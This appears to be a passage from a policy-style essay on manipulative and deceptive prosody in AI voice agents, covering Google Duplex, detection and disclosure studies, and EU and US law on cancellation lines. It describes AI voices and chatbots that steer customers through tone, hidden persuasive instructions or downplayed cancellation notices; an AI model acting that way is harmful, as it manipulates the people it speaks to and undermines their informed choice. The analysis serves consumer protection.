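This is different from the voices that slowed down when a developer asked for a "polite and formal" reading. That developer didn't plan the slower pace either, but wasn't using it to get anything from customers. If the company later learns that the slow reading raises renewals and keeps it for that reason alone, it is then using the pace to get something from them. Similarly, an employee who listened to the winning recording before the company adopted it would probably hear the drop in volume at the end, and keeping it after that would be a deliberate choice.

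## Deception and what disclosure changes

Deception always involves a false belief, but manipulation can leave every belief accurate. For example, a voice that gets quieter on "unless you cancel before then" can steer customers without telling them anything false. Suppose instead that a museum's AI audio guide breathes between sentences and says "um" before a difficult name, so visitors assume that a curator recorded it. They are deceived about who is speaking, but not manipulated, because the museum isn't trying to make them do anything.

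Sunstein counts only intentional cases as deception. For voices, it makes sense to also count cases where a company knows that listeners hold a false belief and doesn't correct it, since the museum could do so with one line on a sign.

A voice can falsely suggest that the speaker is human, feels something, or is sure of what it says. A listener who is right about one of these can still be wrong about another. For example, someone who knows that a renewal agent is a machine may still believe the wrong price it quotes because it sounds certain.

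### Google Duplex

In May 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played a recording of Duplex, a system that phoned restaurants and hair salons to make bookings. The audience of developers cheered. According to Scientific American, the receptionist in the recording had no idea she was talking to an AI. Montgomery reported in *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls* that the technology critic Zeynep Tufekci accused Google of "adding 'ummm' and 'aaah' to deceive the human on the other end". Other critics called it "deception by design". Speech Technology's *Google’s Duplex Lets a Bot Be Your Voice* adds that the calls lacked an earcon, a short signature sound that could have marked the caller as a machine.

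*Google Duplex*, by two of Google's engineers (Leviathan and Matias, 2018), explains where the hesitations came from. Duplex put in a "hmm" or an "uh" where it joined very different fragments of sound, or where it needed a moment to process what it had heard. People expect an instant answer to a simple remark such as "hello?", so for these Duplex switched to faster, less reliable speech recognition and often replied more hesitantly. After a complicated sentence, it sometimes waited longer than it had to, because a quick reply felt unnatural.

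An "uh" during real processing correctly indicates that the system isn't ready, and a hesitant reply after poor recognition correctly indicates that it may have misheard. A delay added for effect suggests thought that isn't taking place. The receptionist can't tell these hesitations apart, and all of them make the caller sound human, so even an accurate one can mislead the receptionist into thinking a person is calling.

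Google promised to build disclosure into Duplex and had done so by June. *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout* (Nakashima, 2018) describes two versions. In one, the voice introduced itself as "Google's automated booking service". In the other, it said, "I'm the Google Assistant, calling to make a reservation for a client," before mentioning that the call was automated. The first is clearer, because a busy receptionist could easily mistake "Google Assistant" for a person's job title. In Popular Science's *This is what it’s like to speak with Google’s reservation-making AI service*, a reporter asked the caller whether it was a human or a computer, and it replied that it was an automated service.

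Duplex kept its hesitations. In a test call that Nakashima describes, it gave its notice and immediately said, "Um, can I book a table". The "um" no longer suggests a human caller to a listener who has understood the notice, but it might lead someone who half heard the notice over kitchen noise to think the caller is human.

Google's vice president Scott Huffman denied trying to trick anyone. He told reporters that people had hung up on an early, stilted prototype, and that the success rate rose each time the team made the voice more natural. That is a reasonable argument for a natural voice, but people may have stayed on the line either because the conversation was easier to follow or because they thought a person was calling. Google could have distinguished between these explanations by clearly disclosing on every call that the caller was automated and leaving the hesitations out of half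 the calls.

Google's newer calling service also begins each call by announcing that it is automated, according to TechSpot's *Hate calling businesses?*. A business that doesn't want these calls can tell Google so during the call, for example by saying "Please stop calling my business." This makes the notice more useful, because staff who learn that a machine is calling can ask for the calls to stop.

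### Feelings and certainty

Listeners can recognise emotions in synthetic voices. Fan and Liu (2025), in *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, had 38 people in China listen to neutral Mandarin sentences, such as "The package will arrive today", in happy, sad, angry, fearful and neutral voices. Participants picked the right emotion for 80 percent of the human recordings and 73 percent of the synthetic ones, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. The gap was largest for sadness, which they recognised in 82 percent of the human recordings and 70 percent of the synthetic ones.

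A listener can hear that a voice sounds sad without believing that the speaker is sad. The tone becomes misleading when a customer takes it as a sign of real feeling, such as sympathy for her because she has lost her job. Nobody can reliably establish whether an AI system feels anything, but the developer can know that the tone is poor evidence without settling that question. If a prompt asks for "a little involuntary giggle", as one of OpenAI's samples does, the model giggles because of the prompt, and the giggle is not involuntary.

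However, learning that the speaker is a machine doesn't correct a false impression of certainty. A firm synthetic tone is weak evidence that an answer is right, but disclosure could even strengthen the impression, because a customer who learns that she is talking to the company's computer may assume that it reads the price straight from her account.

### Dishonest anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism is attributing human characteristics to things that aren't human. In 2017, the law professor Margot Kaminski and three co-authors proposed that robots should use it honestly, and in 2019 Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger analysed how a design can be dishonest. For example, a robot might close its eyes while a camera elsewhere in its body keeps recording. A person whose eyes are closed isn't watching, so the robot's owner wrongly assumes the same of the robot and relaxes.

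For a voice, the idea might go like this. A human-like feature is dishonest if

1. in people, the feature usually goes with some fact,
2. listeners rely on that connection, often without thinking,
3. the connection doesn't hold for the machine, and
4. the designer knows this, or should know it, and does nothing to correct the impression.

Whispering is the closest vocal equivalent of the closed eyes. People whisper so that nobody else will hear. A companion app that whispers "you can tell me" while sending the recording to a company's servers meets all four conditions if users confide more as a result. Listening sounds can also meet them. When a person says "mhmm", it usually means they are following. A quota of such sounds, like the one for OpenAI's sample coach, applies whether or not the system has understood anything.

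Breaths are a milder case. Listeners rely on them for little except the impression that a person is speaking, so most of the problem disappears once they know the voice is artificial. An audible breath also marks the end of a phrase and can make a long sentence easier to follow. The definition therefore doesn't rule out every human-like feature, but applying it requires evidence about what listeners rely on, and nobody has collected that evidence for most features.

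### The comparison with actors

Defenders of expressive voices can answer that nobody accuses an actor of lying. The audience knows that the man playing Hamlet isn't grieving, and customers know much the same about a call-centre worker's "I'm sorry to hear that". Their argument is short:

1. Deception requires a false belief.
2. Someone who knows that the speaker is a machine doesn't believe it has the feelings it expresses.
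3. Therefore, an expressive voice doesn't deceive anyone who knows that the speaker is a machine.

The second premise is often true, especially where people expect a performance. In *Who cares about artificial intelligence?*, an experiment from the University of Vienna, audiobook listeners rated excerpts read by AI voices and professional actors almost the same. A narrator who weeps as a character is acting, whether human or AI. *New research reveals Australians’ concerns about authenticity and trust in Voice AI* (Nickels, 2026) describes a pilot survey of 61 people who worried less about AI voices in fiction than in factual programmes. The sample was tiny, but the difference fits the comparison with actors.

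A theatre audience, though, can tell from the stage and curtain that the actors are performing. On a renewal call, a customer may know that the agent is a machine but not whether its sympathetic tone means it can help her. A human worker who sounds sorry may be about to waive a fee, so his tone gives her some reason to keep talking. If the machine sounds equally sorry but can't waive anything, she may overestimate her chances even if she doesn't believe it has feelings.

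The convention also has a drawback. An actor who sees a real fire backstage has trouble warning the audience, because they assume his alarm is part of the play. If customers learned to treat everything in a synthetic voice as performance, they would also ignore a hesitation that a careful designer had tied to real doubt about the price.

The argument is strongest when a customer knows that the agent feels nothing but still feels guilty about hanging up, much as people cry at films. She has no false belief, so the voice hasn't deceived her. The company may still be manipulating her if it chose a hurt tone to keep her on the line.

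### Whether people can hear the difference

All of this assumes that listeners know when they are hearing a machine. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, tested whether people can tell, using an online game in which 1,768 players judged single recordings, about half of them synthetic and produced by 138 systems. Compared with a similar game from 2021, the share of synthetic recordings that players recognised hardly changed, from 72.9 to 71.2 percent, but the share of real recordings they recognised fell from 72.7 to 64.1 percent. Synthetic speech from commercial systems was the hardest to recognise, at 61.3 percent.

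Müller and Choong conclude that people haven't got worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech but have become more suspicious of real speech. The first part doesn't follow. Suspicious listeners call more recordings fake, so they should also catch more of the fakes, and these players caught slightly fewer. A standard measure of discrimination, d′, separates ability from suspicion:

d′ = z(share of synthetic recordings called fake) − z(share of real recordings called fake)

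where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0. For 2021 this gives z(0.729) − z(0.273), or 1.21. For 2026 it gives z(0.712) − z(0.359), or 0.92. Players with the ability of 2021 and the suspicion of 2026 would have caught about 80 percent of the fakes. So people seem to have become more suspicious and also worse at telling the difference. The recordings changed between the two games, including at least some of the real ones, so part of the decline may come from real clips that sound odd.

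The conditions also favored the players, who expected fakes, could replay each clip and learned after every answer whether they were right. Accuracy rose from 67 percent in the first five rounds to 71 percent after fifteen. But the game showed the most convincing fakes more often, which made it harder.

A conversation can make a synthetic voice easier to detect than a single clip does. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) played people recorded dialogues of 20 to 60 seconds and asked whether one of the speakers was a machine. Listeners judged the nine speech-to-speech systems to be human 7 to 31 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for real people speaking English and 70 percent for real people speaking Chinese. The systems had mechanically regular rhythm and intonation, weak or misplaced stress, and few fillers or breaths. However, the judgments date from September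 2025 or earlier, before GPT-Live, and developers can use these findings to make their systems sound more human.

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, examined whether the setting affects what people hear. They asked 47 Americans to act as moderators for a social media platform and mark any part of 20 recordings that sounded artificial. The researchers varied three cues:

- Some participants read that the audio came from a groundbreaking new technology, and others that it came from somebody targeting the platform's users.
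- Before each recording, participants saw either pleasant or unpleasant pictures.
- Half of the recordings, chosen at random, carried the label "This originates from a verified source".

None of the cues had a clear overall effect on how much synthetic speech people found, though they did affect how people worked. With the "verified" label, participants spent about half a minute less on each recording but were more likely to place a marker and then remove it. Context may still matter, because with so few people the margins of error for the story and the pictures were about 9 percentage points. The task also put everyone on guard, which probably weakened the cues' effects.

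In the paper's most striking result, participants marked only 8.3 percent of the fully synthetic audio and, as a group, classified none of the five fully synthetic recordings correctly. These figures understate how well participants detected synthetic speech. They could mark a stretch of audio or place a single flag, which covered about half a second. Because every recording lasted more than 10 seconds, someone who immediately recognised a voice as synthetic and placed one flag would score about 5 percent. A recording also counted as fully synthetic only if the group's markers covered more than 70 percent of it. The group classified all five as partly synthetic. Participants also rated the synthetic voices clearly lower for quality, so they heard something wrong even when they didn't mark much of the audio.

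### Learning the truth afterwards

In May and June 2026, the research company Crowd React Media ran a blind test with 1,326 weekly radio listeners aged 18 to 45. Half heard a professional actor read a station promotion and a Mother's Day reminder, and half heard an AI voice read the same scripts. They rated what they heard, guessed whether the voice was human, and then learned the answer. The main figures come from Radio Ink's *Study*:

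| | Heard the actor | Heard the AI voice |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the voice was human | 59% | 55% |
| Found the first recording appealing | 60% | 61% |
| Felt more favourable after learning the source | 48% | 25% |
| Felt less favourable after learning the source | 4% | 20% |

Before the reveal, the groups differed by 4 points in the first row, which is within the margin of error of about 5, so there is no good evidence that listeners could tell the voices apart. Ratings of credibility and authenticity didn't differ significantly either. The actor did better only at being funny, with 33 percent against 26. AI voices in advertisements were less convincing in a study commissioned by an advertising company, where 37 percent of listeners took them for human, according to PPC Land.

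Radio Online's *Study* reports that reactions to the human and AI recordings differed significantly after the reveal. Slightly more people warmed to the AI recording than turned against it, although the usual summary is that people dislike AI voices once they know. Most of the gap comes from people who were pleased to learn they had heard a human. A station that discloses its AI voice may therefore lose few listeners outright, but it misses the goodwill a human voice would have gained.

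The complaints were mostly about honesty. One listener wrote, "It feels like the station is lying to listeners", and participants in the Australian pilot said they felt "disappointed and cheated" when they realised what they had been hearing. It would help to know whether the displeased radio listeners were the ones who had guessed wrong. If all of them had taken the AI voice for a human, they would be 20 of every 55 people it fooled, or 36 percent.

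### The label on an emotional voice

In a second experiment, Fan and Liu told 26 people that they would hear human voices and 27 others that they would hear AI voices. Both groups heard the same mixture of human and synthetic recordings in angry, happy, neutral and sad tones. In short scenarios, the speaker changed a timetable, judged a project, gave personal advice or asked for a donation.

People who believed the speaker was human gave higher ratings for trust and empathy. They also rated themselves about 15 points more likely, on a 100-point scale, to follow the advice, and were much more willing to donate, though nobody gave any money. The recordings were the same, so the label alone caused these differences.

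The size of the effect depends on the emotion. Fan and Liu report that the human label raised trust by 1.16 points out of 7 "overall", but their statistical model lets the effect vary with emotion and seems to use anger as its baseline. If so, 1.16 is the effect for angry voices, where the label mattered most. The reported effect on empathy is 1.25, which by the same reading applies to angry voices and falls to about 0.5 for sad ones (1.25 − 0.78). Perhaps people assume that an angry colleague has a reason to be angry but see an angry machine as badly made.

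This was a small experiment at one university. Because it had no group without a label, it can't show whether the word "AI" lowered trust or the word "human" raised it, though the radio test suggests that some of the difference came from added trust in humans. Still, it is the most direct evidence that disclosure can weaken the effect of an emotional tone. A company that tunes its voice to sound caring therefore has a reason to make the disclosure easy to miss.

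### "This is an AI" and "this is meant to persuade you"

A listener can know that a speaker is an AI without knowing what it is trying to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared the effects of disclosing that a chatbot is an AI and disclosing its goal. Their 1,500 British participants each had a short typed conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Everyone had the same chatbot, which was instructed to persuade people with facts and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them.

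One group saw no notice. A second saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that the chatbot was not a person, followed by a banner that stayed on the screen. A third saw the same card with added text explaining that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, which methods it would use, and that it would not admit any of this. The card quoted part of the instructions.

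On a 100-point scale, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 with the AI notice. A fuller notice that also disclosed the intent cut the shift to 6.3 points. People who saw the fuller notice mentally argued against the chatbot more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier.

The AI notice failed because most people learned nothing from it. Between 98 and 99 percent of people in every group knew that they had been talking to an AI, and 30 percent of those who saw no notice wrongly remembered one. On a telephone call, people may not know this, because a good synthetic voice may fool half of the listeners. A spoken "I'm an automated agent" would tell those listeners something new, and Fan and Liu's results suggest that it would affect how they responded.

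Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite some evidence against this, an experiment with typed dialogues in which an AI persuaded people about equally well whether they believed it was a human or a machine. That needn't contradict Fan and Liu. A fact about tax policy is just as relevant whether a human or a machine mentions it, but a sad voice matters more if the speaker is actually sad. If this explanation is right, telling people that a voice is artificial should weaken its emotional appeals more than its arguments.

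Halving the chatbot's persuasive effect isn't necessarily an improvement either, since some of the facts it used may have been good reasons to change one's mind. A better test would mix sound arguments with bad ones and measure whether the notice reduces the effect of the bad ones more. The experiment also can't show which part of the fuller notice worked, because the intent, the methods and the secrecy were disclosed together.

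Participants who saw the fuller notice found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A company that is honest about its intentions may therefore do worse than a competitor that keeps quiet, so few are likely to volunteer this information.

### When a label did little

A shopping experiment had less encouraging results. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a large catalogue. They had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

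| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified what was promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

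The last column shows people's average score for identifying promoted books. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

Even with a warning and a label on every sponsored book, 55.5 percent of people chose one, down from 61.2 percent. The drop wasn't statistically significant, but the label may still have had an effect. The margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 1. Even a fall of 12 points would leave most of the chatbot's influence in place.

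Salvi and colleagues also ran a check that the experiments on voices lacked. Participants chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, then chose again after learning which books were sponsored. In each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points. The drop was as large in the group whose labels had already identified the sponsored books, so many people had apparently seen the information without using it.

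The stakes were low, however. Only 30 to 39 percent of people in each group wanted their book more than a dollar, so most had little reason to resist a recommendation. This may be one reason the label did less than the fuller notice in the experiment on policies. Shoppers also see the word "Sponsored" every day and have learned to skip it, while few people have ever read a chatbot's secret instructions to change users' minds.

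### What a spoken notice would need

Both experiments used text, so neither shows what effect a spoken notice would have. Giving the notice during a telephone call instead of on a screen creates several problems.

Length limits what a spoken disclosure can include. The fuller card in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had around 200 words, which would take more than a minute to say at 180 words per minute, and few customers would wait that long. The renewal agent could instead say, "I'm an automated agent for the company, and my job is to persuade you to keep your plan." That takes six seconds, but it leaves out the methods and the quoted instructions, which may have accounted for much of the card's effect.

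A spoken notice also disappears, whereas the banner stayed on the screen for the whole conversation. Three minutes into a call, a customer may have forgotten the first sentence, or may have taken the phone from her husband after it was spoken. The agent could repeat the notice just before it asks for a decision. An earcon every minute or so would be less intrusive, but it could only remind people that the caller is a machine, not that it is designed to get something from them.

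The notice also has prosody. An agent could say every word of "my job is to persuade you" but hurry through it, drop its volume, or laugh so that it sounds like a joke. A fair notice would have the same pace and loudness as the offer, and the company could check whether customers took it in by asking them afterwards who had called and what the caller wanted. In the text experiment, 98 percent of those who saw only the AI notice remembered it. If only half of telephone customers remembered the spoken notice, the agent would need to say it more slowly or at a better point in the call.

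The hardest problem is that a spoken notice could reduce the effect of the agent's arguments without changing the effect of its tone. A customer who knows the agent is trying to persuade her can question its claim that the plan is good value, but a gentle fall in pitch gives her no claim to question.

To find out, a company could randomly give customers either a plain or a persuasive delivery of the same script, each with or without the six-second notice. The important result would be how much the notice reduces the difference in renewals between the two deliveries. If the persuasive voice raises renewals by 5 percentage points and the notice halves that, detecting the change reliably would take about 12,000 calls in each of the four groups. That is less than half the number Jia and colleagues analysed.

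## What the law prohibits and what it leaves open

Few laws mention prosody, and most of those that do require companies to speak disclosures loudly and slowly enough for people to understand. General rules against manipulation, deception and unfair practices determine whether a company may choose a gentle voice because it keeps more customers. Leschanowsky and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by De Conca for the view that legal frameworks largely overlook deceptive patterns in voice applications.

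A hypothetical subscription company uses an AI agent to answer its cancellation line. The company tried several tones on live calls and chose a gentle one, which raised the share of callers who stayed subscribed from 40 to 45 percent. The agent says it is an AI, states every price correctly, and cancels the subscription if the caller insists.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It binds both the developer that supplies an AI system and the company that uses it, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, an authority has to establish four things:

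1. Somebody placed the AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques had the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. That means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
4. The changed behaviour causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

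The prohibition also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats as a fifth condition.

Subliminal techniques work beyond conscious awareness. The Commission's examples include spoken messages played at low volume or masked by other sounds, which influence people who don't notice hearing them. By contrast, a cancellation instruction that gets quieter works when people miss the message. It is closer to misdirection, another of the Commission's examples, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people overlook another.

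Under a broad reading of the guidelines, a gentle tone might count as subliminal even though callers can hear it. The guidelines also describe subliminal techniques as ones that leave people unaware of how an influence works or how it affects their decisions, and callers may not realize that the tone is affecting theirs.

A purposefully manipulative technique is designed to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting biases or weaknesses. People may notice it and still be unable to resist. The Commission's examples of techniques don't include tone of voice, pitch or pace. The closest example is background sound that makes users anxious, and a needlessly urgent voice could have a similar effect.

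No human has to intend the manipulation for the ban to apply. The European Commission points out that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. The ban could therefore cover software that learns to end a renewal notice quietly because that version sells best. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the provider has taken suitable precautions, but a company that rewards its software only for renewals would struggle to rely on this exception.

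Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. One example is a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to impersonate a friend or relative in a scam. It's unclear whether a firm tone counts as misleading information when an AI agent has no good grounds for the price it quotes.

The third condition excludes minor influences and lawful persuasion. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that a system can appeal to emotions and stay outside the ban if it is transparent and gives accurate information, which is a good defence for the gentle agent. But the Commission's account of an informed decision includes understanding how the system might affect one's own behaviour, and hardly any caller knows that the tone gained the company five percentage points.

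Most commercial uses of prosody do not meet the fourth condition, so the prohibition does not cover them. The guidelines' closest example to an expressive voice is a companion app that imitates human speech patterns and emotions. The app makes users emotionally dependent and can cause psychological harm, including suicidal behaviour. An expressive voice can therefore be part of a prohibited system, but this harm is far worse than an unwanted subscription.

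The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A company that tries out tones of voice on real customers is still subject to the ban, even if it calls the tests research.

### The duty to disclose an AI

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that they inform those people they are dealing with an AI. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. No notice is required where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but it rarely will be with a good synthetic voice on the telephone. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendment to the Act that summer postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but not this one.

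The agent doesn't have to add that its job is to keep customers, or that the company chose its tone for that purpose. But an AI notice doesn't guarantee that the system is lawful. The European Commission notes that some deceptive techniques may distort behaviour despite a notice, and Article 5 could then apply if its other conditions are met.

A company has further duties if its agent changes tone when a caller sounds frustrated. Inferring emotions from someone's voice is emotion recognition. The Act bans some uses of it and treats the rest as high-risk, and Article 50(3) requires the company to tell people when it is used on them. These duties don't apply if the agent uses the same gentle tone for everybody, because that involves no emotion recognition.

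### Unfair practices and dark patterns in Europe

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 fits the cancellation line better. It covers conduct before, during and after a sale, online and offline. Three of its rules could apply to prosody:

- A practice can be misleading because of its overall presentation, even if every fact is correct. A company also mustn't provide important information in an unclear way, which could include mumbling or hurrying through the right to cancel.
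- A practice can be aggressive if it significantly impairs freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Relevant factors include onerous barriers to ending a contract and exploiting a misfortune that the company knows about. A hurt tone aimed at a customer who has just said she lost her job might qualify.
- Any other practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour.

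An authority only has to prove that the practice was likely to change people's behaviour, not that it did, and it doesn't have to show significant harm. According to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 4 Digital Subscriptions*, the directive can also cover "confirmshaming", repeated emotional prompts that press people to reconsider. Under guidance on the directive, cancelling should be as easy as subscribing.

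Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits dark patterns, but only on online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks. A subscription company's own telephone line isn't an online platform, so the article doesn't apply to it. The article also excludes practices that the unfair-practices directive or EU data protection law already covers.

Data protection law matters when a voice asks for personal data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, European data protection authorities consider dark patterns a breach of the duty to process data fairly. They could apply this to a voice that rushes the word "Decline" when asking for consent, even if no one lost money.

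On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the directive with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces from platforms to every trader with an online interface. The proposal would also create a blacklist of deceptive designs, which the Commission could extend without a new act of the legislature. The Commission itself could impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements.

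An agent inside an app would clearly be part of an online interface, but a telephone line might not be. The proposal's general rules on unfair practices would still apply to telephone calls, because they cover offline conduct too. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, argue that the Commission should be able to update the whole blacklist, not just the digital part. Otherwise it might be able to ban a vocal trick in an app but not on the telephone. They also welcome a clarification that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", which would make it harder for a company to argue that a customer who stays hasn't decided anything.

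The proposed rules are not yet binding. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

### Federal rules in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if

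1. it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers,
2. they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and
3. benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

Neither definition mentions prosody, but the FTC's standard for spoken disclosures covers it. In its endorsement guides, for example, the FTC calls for a volume, speed and cadence that let ordinary consumers easily hear and understand the disclosure. An agent that rushes or mumbles a required notice therefore fails to give it properly.

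The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 also requires companies that sell subscriptions online to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims about enrolment in Prime and obstacles to cancelling it. A broader FTC rule would have made cancelling at least as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because of a procedural error.

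In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Companies therefore generally need people's consent before calling them with such a voice, and written consent for marketing calls. In August 2024 the FCC proposed making callers disclose their use of AI at the start of a call.

The 2024 ruling became less authoritative in June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that trial courts needn't follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act in private lawsuits. Courts may well agree with it anyway, since a synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense. The consent rule applies equally to a flat voice and a charming one. It covers renewal calls that a company makes, but not calls that customers make to a cancellation line.

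### State laws

State disclosure laws differ in which conversations they cover. California's 2018 bot law prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. It covers bots on websites and apps, so it probably doesn't cover telephone agents. Maine's broader 2025 law requires a business to give clear notice if a reasonable consumer could mistake its chatbot for a human, and its definition of a chatbot includes spoken conversation. Utah generally requires a business to disclose its AI when a customer clearly asks, with stricter rules for some licensed professions.

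New York and California also have laws on companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and requires a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours in a long one. California's took effect in January 2026 and requires a notice when a reasonable person might think the companion is human. Operators in California must also send a reminder every three hours to users they know are minors. Both laws exclude ordinary customer-service agents.

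California's law exempts smart speakers too, but only those that neither sustain a relationship with the user nor produce outputs likely to elicit emotional responses. A manufacturer could therefore lose the exemption by making its speaker's voice more expressive. This is one of the few cases where tone might determine whether a law applies.

California's automatic renewal law applies most directly to cancellation calls. A company may offer a discount or explain the benefits of staying, but only after it clearly tells the caller that saying "cancel" at any time will complete the cancellation. Once the caller says it, the company must act promptly. The law defines a clear spoken disclosure by its "volume and cadence", so a company can't comply by whispering or rushing the instruction, but it can make its offer in any tone.

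### Proving a case about the cancellation line

The gentle agent would cause different difficulties under each rule:

| Rule | What somebody would have to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A prohibited technique, an appreciably impaired decision and significant harm | The cost to each customer is small |
| EU unfair-practices directive | Misleading, aggressive or unprofessional conduct that is likely to change the average consumer's decision | A gentle tone may be ordinary courtesy |
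| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | An online interface that is likely to deceive, manipulate or materially distort behaviour | A telephone line may not be an online interface |
| FTC, deception | A misleading impression about something important | The tone makes no definite claim |
| FTC, unfairness | Substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | Callers can insist on cancelling |
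| California's renewal law | An unclear instruction about cancelling, or delay after the caller says "cancel" | The agent may follow both rules and still persuade people |

The company's own test report would be the best evidence, because it shows that the tone changes decisions and that the company chose the tone for that reason. Under the AI Act, the aim of distorting behaviour can satisfy the third condition even without proof of the effect. But the report doesn't show significant harm, and a company that wanted to please its customers might also have chosen a gentle tone.

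Suppose 100,000 people call the line in a year. About 5,000 of them stay because of the voice. If each pays $12 a month for six months of a service they don't want, they lose $72 each, or $360,000 in total. This is an upper estimate, because some will be glad they stayed.

The European Commission lists the number of people affected among the factors that make harm significant, along with severity, duration and people's vulnerability, but says the effect on individuals should always be material and significant. The number of people affected can therefore strengthen a case, but 5,000 losses of $72 apparently wouldn't amount to a prohibited harm for that reason alone. A loss of $72 might be significant for somebody in severe poverty, so an authority would have a better case if the company had aimed the voice at such customers. The FTC's policy on unfairness is more favourable to a case based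 on many small losses, because a small harm to many people can count as substantial injury.

An individual customer who sued for the $72 would also have trouble proving that the voice caused her loss, because it made the difference for only about one in nine of those who stayed. In an ordinary civil case, she has to show that it more likely than not did. Retention figures can show that only if the voice more than doubles the share of callers who stay, here from 40 to over 80 percent. Some American courts apply the same doubling test to statistical evidence that a drug or chemical caused an illness. A recording could help her, for example if it showed that she had asked to cancel three times before the agent persuaded her to stay.

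European consumer law avoids this problem by considering a typical customer instead of a particular one. The company could still argue that the average consumer is unaffected, since 95 callers in 100 would make the same decision with either voice. But under the Commission's guidelines, the average-consumer test isn't statistical, so an authority doesn't need to show that the practice affected a certain percentage of people. For the same reason, no particular rise in retention in the test report automatically makes a tone unlawful. The court has to judge how a reasonably attentive person would typically react.

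Lawmakers can also set fixed damages. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a person can claim $500 for each unlawful call without proving a financial loss of that size. A similar rule against hurried or inaudible cancellation instructions would be fairly easy to apply, because a recording would show whether the agent broke it, but a fixed penalty for speaking too gently would make no sense.

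### Design safeguards

Dubiel and colleagues recommend guidelines that would give competing options equivalent vocal qualities. An auditor could check this by measuring the pitch, pace and loudness of each option. The evidence for the guidelines is suggestive, since people in the Dubiel experiment tended to choose meals read by the better voices. In the experiment on "Accept" and "Decline", speeding up one of them shifted people towards accepting, which also supports reading both at the same pace. But the evidence for that shift was weak, and the researchers had expected a faster "Accept" to have the opposite effect, so it's hard to predict how much equal delivery would protect people.

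Equal settings don't guarantee equal prominence either, because the last option in a sentence usually gets the closing fall in pitch and is the one the listener heard most recently. A company could alternate the order between callers, but this would even out the advantage across the whole group, not for any one caller. A more serious objection is that the rule covers only differences between options. The agent on the cancellation line could read "stay" and "cancel" in the same gentle voice and still keep more customers.

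Dubiel and colleagues also suggest letting users choose or adjust the voice. People's tastes in voices differ widely, and speed control clearly helps experienced screen-reader users. Leschanowsky and colleagues note that few interfaces offer speed control, though Apple's Siri has a slider for it.

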